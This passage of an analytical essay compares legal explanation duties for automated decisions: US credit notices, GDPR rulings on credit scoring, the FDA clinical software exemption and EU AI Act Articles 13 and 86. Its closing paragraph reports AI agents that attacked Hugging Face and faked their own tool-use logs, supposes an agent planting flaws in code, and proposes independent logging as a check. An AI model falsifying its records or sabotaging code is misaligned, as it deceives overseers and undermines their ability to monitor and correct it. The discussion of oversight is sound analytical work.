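The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, among 67 documents it withdrew that day. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau as saying that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

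The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, so a lender that can't explain its model's decisions still risks a lawsuit. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. But federal regulators no longer tell lenders that a model's complexity doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. These rules don't require anyone to approve a lender's model in advance, so enforcement depends on examiners and on applicants who suspect that the stated reasons are wrong.

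### The right to an explanation in the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes on its own and that significantly affect someone, such as refusing a loan. Article 15 gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed over whether this meant an explanation of the person's own case or only a general description of the system.

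In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that credit scoring itself counts as an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*). The court rejected the argument that the agency only supplies a score and the lender makes the decision.

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (case C-203/22, 2025), the CJEU ruled on what counts as an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because a complex formula is not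 a concise and intelligible explanation. The complexity of the calculation also did not remove the duty to explain it.

The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A company can do this accurately without understanding its model. Suppose a customer with two late payments scores 580 and needs 600 for a contract. The company reruns the model with one late payment and gets 610. It can then truthfully tell her that one fewer late payment would have got her the contract, and a regulator can confirm this by repeating the run.

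This avoids Rudin's objection to explanations that imitate a model, because the company runs the actual model. But the company can choose which changes to report, and there may be many. If the model uses 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 20 ways to change one of them and 190 ways to change two. A different postcode might also have got the customer her contract, and the company might prefer not to mention that. Leaving it out would probably breach the duty to explain the principles actually applied, but the customer could not tell.

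A customer would need someone with more access to notice problems with an explanation. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure. The authority or court is better equipped than the customer to examine the information, but does so only after a customer has complained.

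### Clinical software that a doctor can review

American law offers developers of some medical software a reward for legibility. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain software from the legal definition of a medical device, which spares its developer the rules for devices, including any review before sale. The exclusion has four conditions:

1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
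2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables her to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document. It replaced a 2022 version, which had attracted criticism according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

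To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose and required inputs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, including its general approach, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. The software should show the doctor relevant facts about her patient and warn her if any are missing.

The guidance lists machine learning as one of the general approaches a developer might summarise. A neural network could therefore qualify even if no one could follow its calculations, provided the documentation was good enough. The FDA does add that it will help the doctor to see clearly how the logic applied to the patient, and that some developers may need to test whether users can actually review the recommendations. Such a test would resemble the trials with real users that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend.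 If it were compulsory, the fourth condition would be a much better measure of legibility.

Under the guidance, software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth condition, because doctors are unlikely to have time for a review and people under time pressure rely too much on automated suggestions. An explanation that is adequate in a clinic can therefore be inadequate in an emergency room. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) explains that the agency used to consider urgency under the third condition as well. A program that predicts a patient's general risk of heart trouble may fall outside the device rules, but one that predicts trouble within the next 24 hours does not.

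The hospital's dosing software would be a borderline case. It recommends one specific treatment, a 2.5 mg dose, and such recommendations normally fail the third condition. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. If several doses would be reasonable, the developer could list them and let the pharmacist choose.

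A developer whose software fails the conditions can still sell it, but must follow the rules for devices. For riskier products, that can mean showing the agency evidence of safety and effectiveness before sale. Developers can therefore either provide a basis that a doctor can review or have the software regulated as a device. This is more flexible than a legibility requirement, and close to London's view that good evidence can replace an explanation.

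### Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legibility requirement for AI in general. It classes some uses as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and several uses by police and courts. Article 13 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that their operation is "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

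This rule governs design, and developers must comply before they sell the system. But the Act does not define "sufficiently". For most of the listed uses, the developer assesses its own compliance and faces fines if the authorities later disagree. A developer could argue that clear instructions and a post-hoc explanation tool make a neural network transparent enough, and the wording of Article 13 does not clearly rule this out. Technical standards or court rulings will have to settle how much more the article requires.

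Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision that they believe significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must describe the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, this applies even if a person made the final choice.

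The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers the uses listed in one annex to the Act, apart from critical infrastructure. Medical devices mostly count as high-risk for a different reason, which is that they are regulated products. If the hospital's dosing software counted as such a product, its developer would have duties to the hospital under Article 13, but a patient harmed by the dose would have no right to an explanation.

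Neither article has had time to change much. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems days before many of those duties would have applied. The Omnibus was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 13 will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028.

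The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, and the original Act set it to apply from 2 August 2026. Even if that date stands, people may struggle to use the right before December 2027, because it depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which are in the same chapter as Article 13.

### Whether the duties changed the models

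The German judgment led election officials to stop using the machines. The effects of the other duties are less clear. Nobody seems to have published a careful comparison of lenders' models before and after an explanation duty took effect, so the evidence consists of a few examples that support different conclusions.

Two cases suggest that firms do change their designs. In 2018 the American credit agency Equifax announced a neural network for credit scoring that could generate reasons for a refusal. Its designers constrained the network so that increasing any one input can move the score in only one direction. This makes the network easier to explain, but not fully readable. SCHUFA went further by announcing a new score that consumers can calculate themselves from 12 criteria. The announcement came after the 2023 ruling, but SCHUFA was also facing political pressure and bad publicity, so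 the ruling may not have been the main cause.

Other examples suggest that firms would rather keep an opaque model and add an explanation. FICO's 2018 challenge asked entrants to explain an opaque model, although American lenders had by then been giving reasons for over forty years. Companies now also sell software that produces reasons for the decisions of complex credit models. In 2022, FinRegLab, a research organisation, and Stanford University researchers tested several of these tools. Some could identify the facts that led to a refusal, but none did best on every test, so a lender's choice of tool could affect the reasons an applicant receives.

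Many lenders have used readable scorecards for decades, which is poor evidence that the duty works because scorecards were already popular before it existed, partly because clerks could add them up by hand. The results for tabular data suggest that scorecards also lose little accuracy, so a weak legal incentive might be enough to persuade a lender to use one. It would probably have much less influence on a developer who had to give up a leading language model.

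The effect of the clinical exemption is also hard to assess. Much of the AI that the FDA has authorised reads medical images, and the exemption's first condition excludes such software however legible it is. Counting authorised products therefore can't show whether the exemption encourages developers to choose legible designs. A better study would follow developers whose software could meet the first three conditions and record how many simplified their models to meet the fourth.

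### What carries over to general-purpose systems

| Rule | Who must be able to understand | Who checks, and when | Could an opaque model comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German voting judgment | Any citizen | Citizens, during and after the vote | Yes, with an independent paper record |
| US credit notices | The refused applicant | Regulators and courts, after the decision | Yes, if the stated reasons are accurate |
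| GDPR | The person affected | An authority or court, usually after a complaint | Yes, if the company can explain how it used her data |
| US clinical exemption | The health professional | The developer, then the FDA if it doubts the claim | Probably, with good documentation |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Usually the developer, before sale | Probably, depending on how courts read "sufficiently" |
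| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | Authorities or courts, after the decision | Yes |

The voting judgment, the clinical exemption and Article 13 concern the design of a system. Credit notices, the GDPR and Article 86 concern individual decisions and affect design only indirectly, by making some models difficult to defend. None of the six requires that anyone be able to follow a model's internal computation. A legibility requirement that did so would be a new kind of rule rather than a simple extension of existing law.

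Rules that require explanations of individual decisions fit general-purpose AI systems poorly. They apply when a company decides something about a particular person, who then has a reason to complain. An AI agent that spends a day rewriting software may make thousands of choices without deciding anything about anyone. If it plants a flaw in the code, these rules entitle nobody to an explanation.

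Article 13 of the AI Act transfers better, but it puts the duty on whoever sells the high-risk system. A small company that builds hiring software on another company's language model would have to make its product transparent without being able to change the model or, in most cases, inspect it. The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to give such companies documentation of the models' capabilities and limits, but this is much less than a design whose workings the companies could explain. A regulator who wanted legible hiring software might have to place part of the duty on the model's developer.

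The independent record is the most useful idea to borrow from the German judgment. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 faked records of their own tool use, so a log that agents write themselves is no more reliable than the voting machine's memory module. Ordinary software outside the agents' control could record every command and file transfer, and an inspector could read that log without understanding the model. Reading it would take more expertise than counting ballots, and the inspector could detect a hidden plan only after the agents had begun to act on it.
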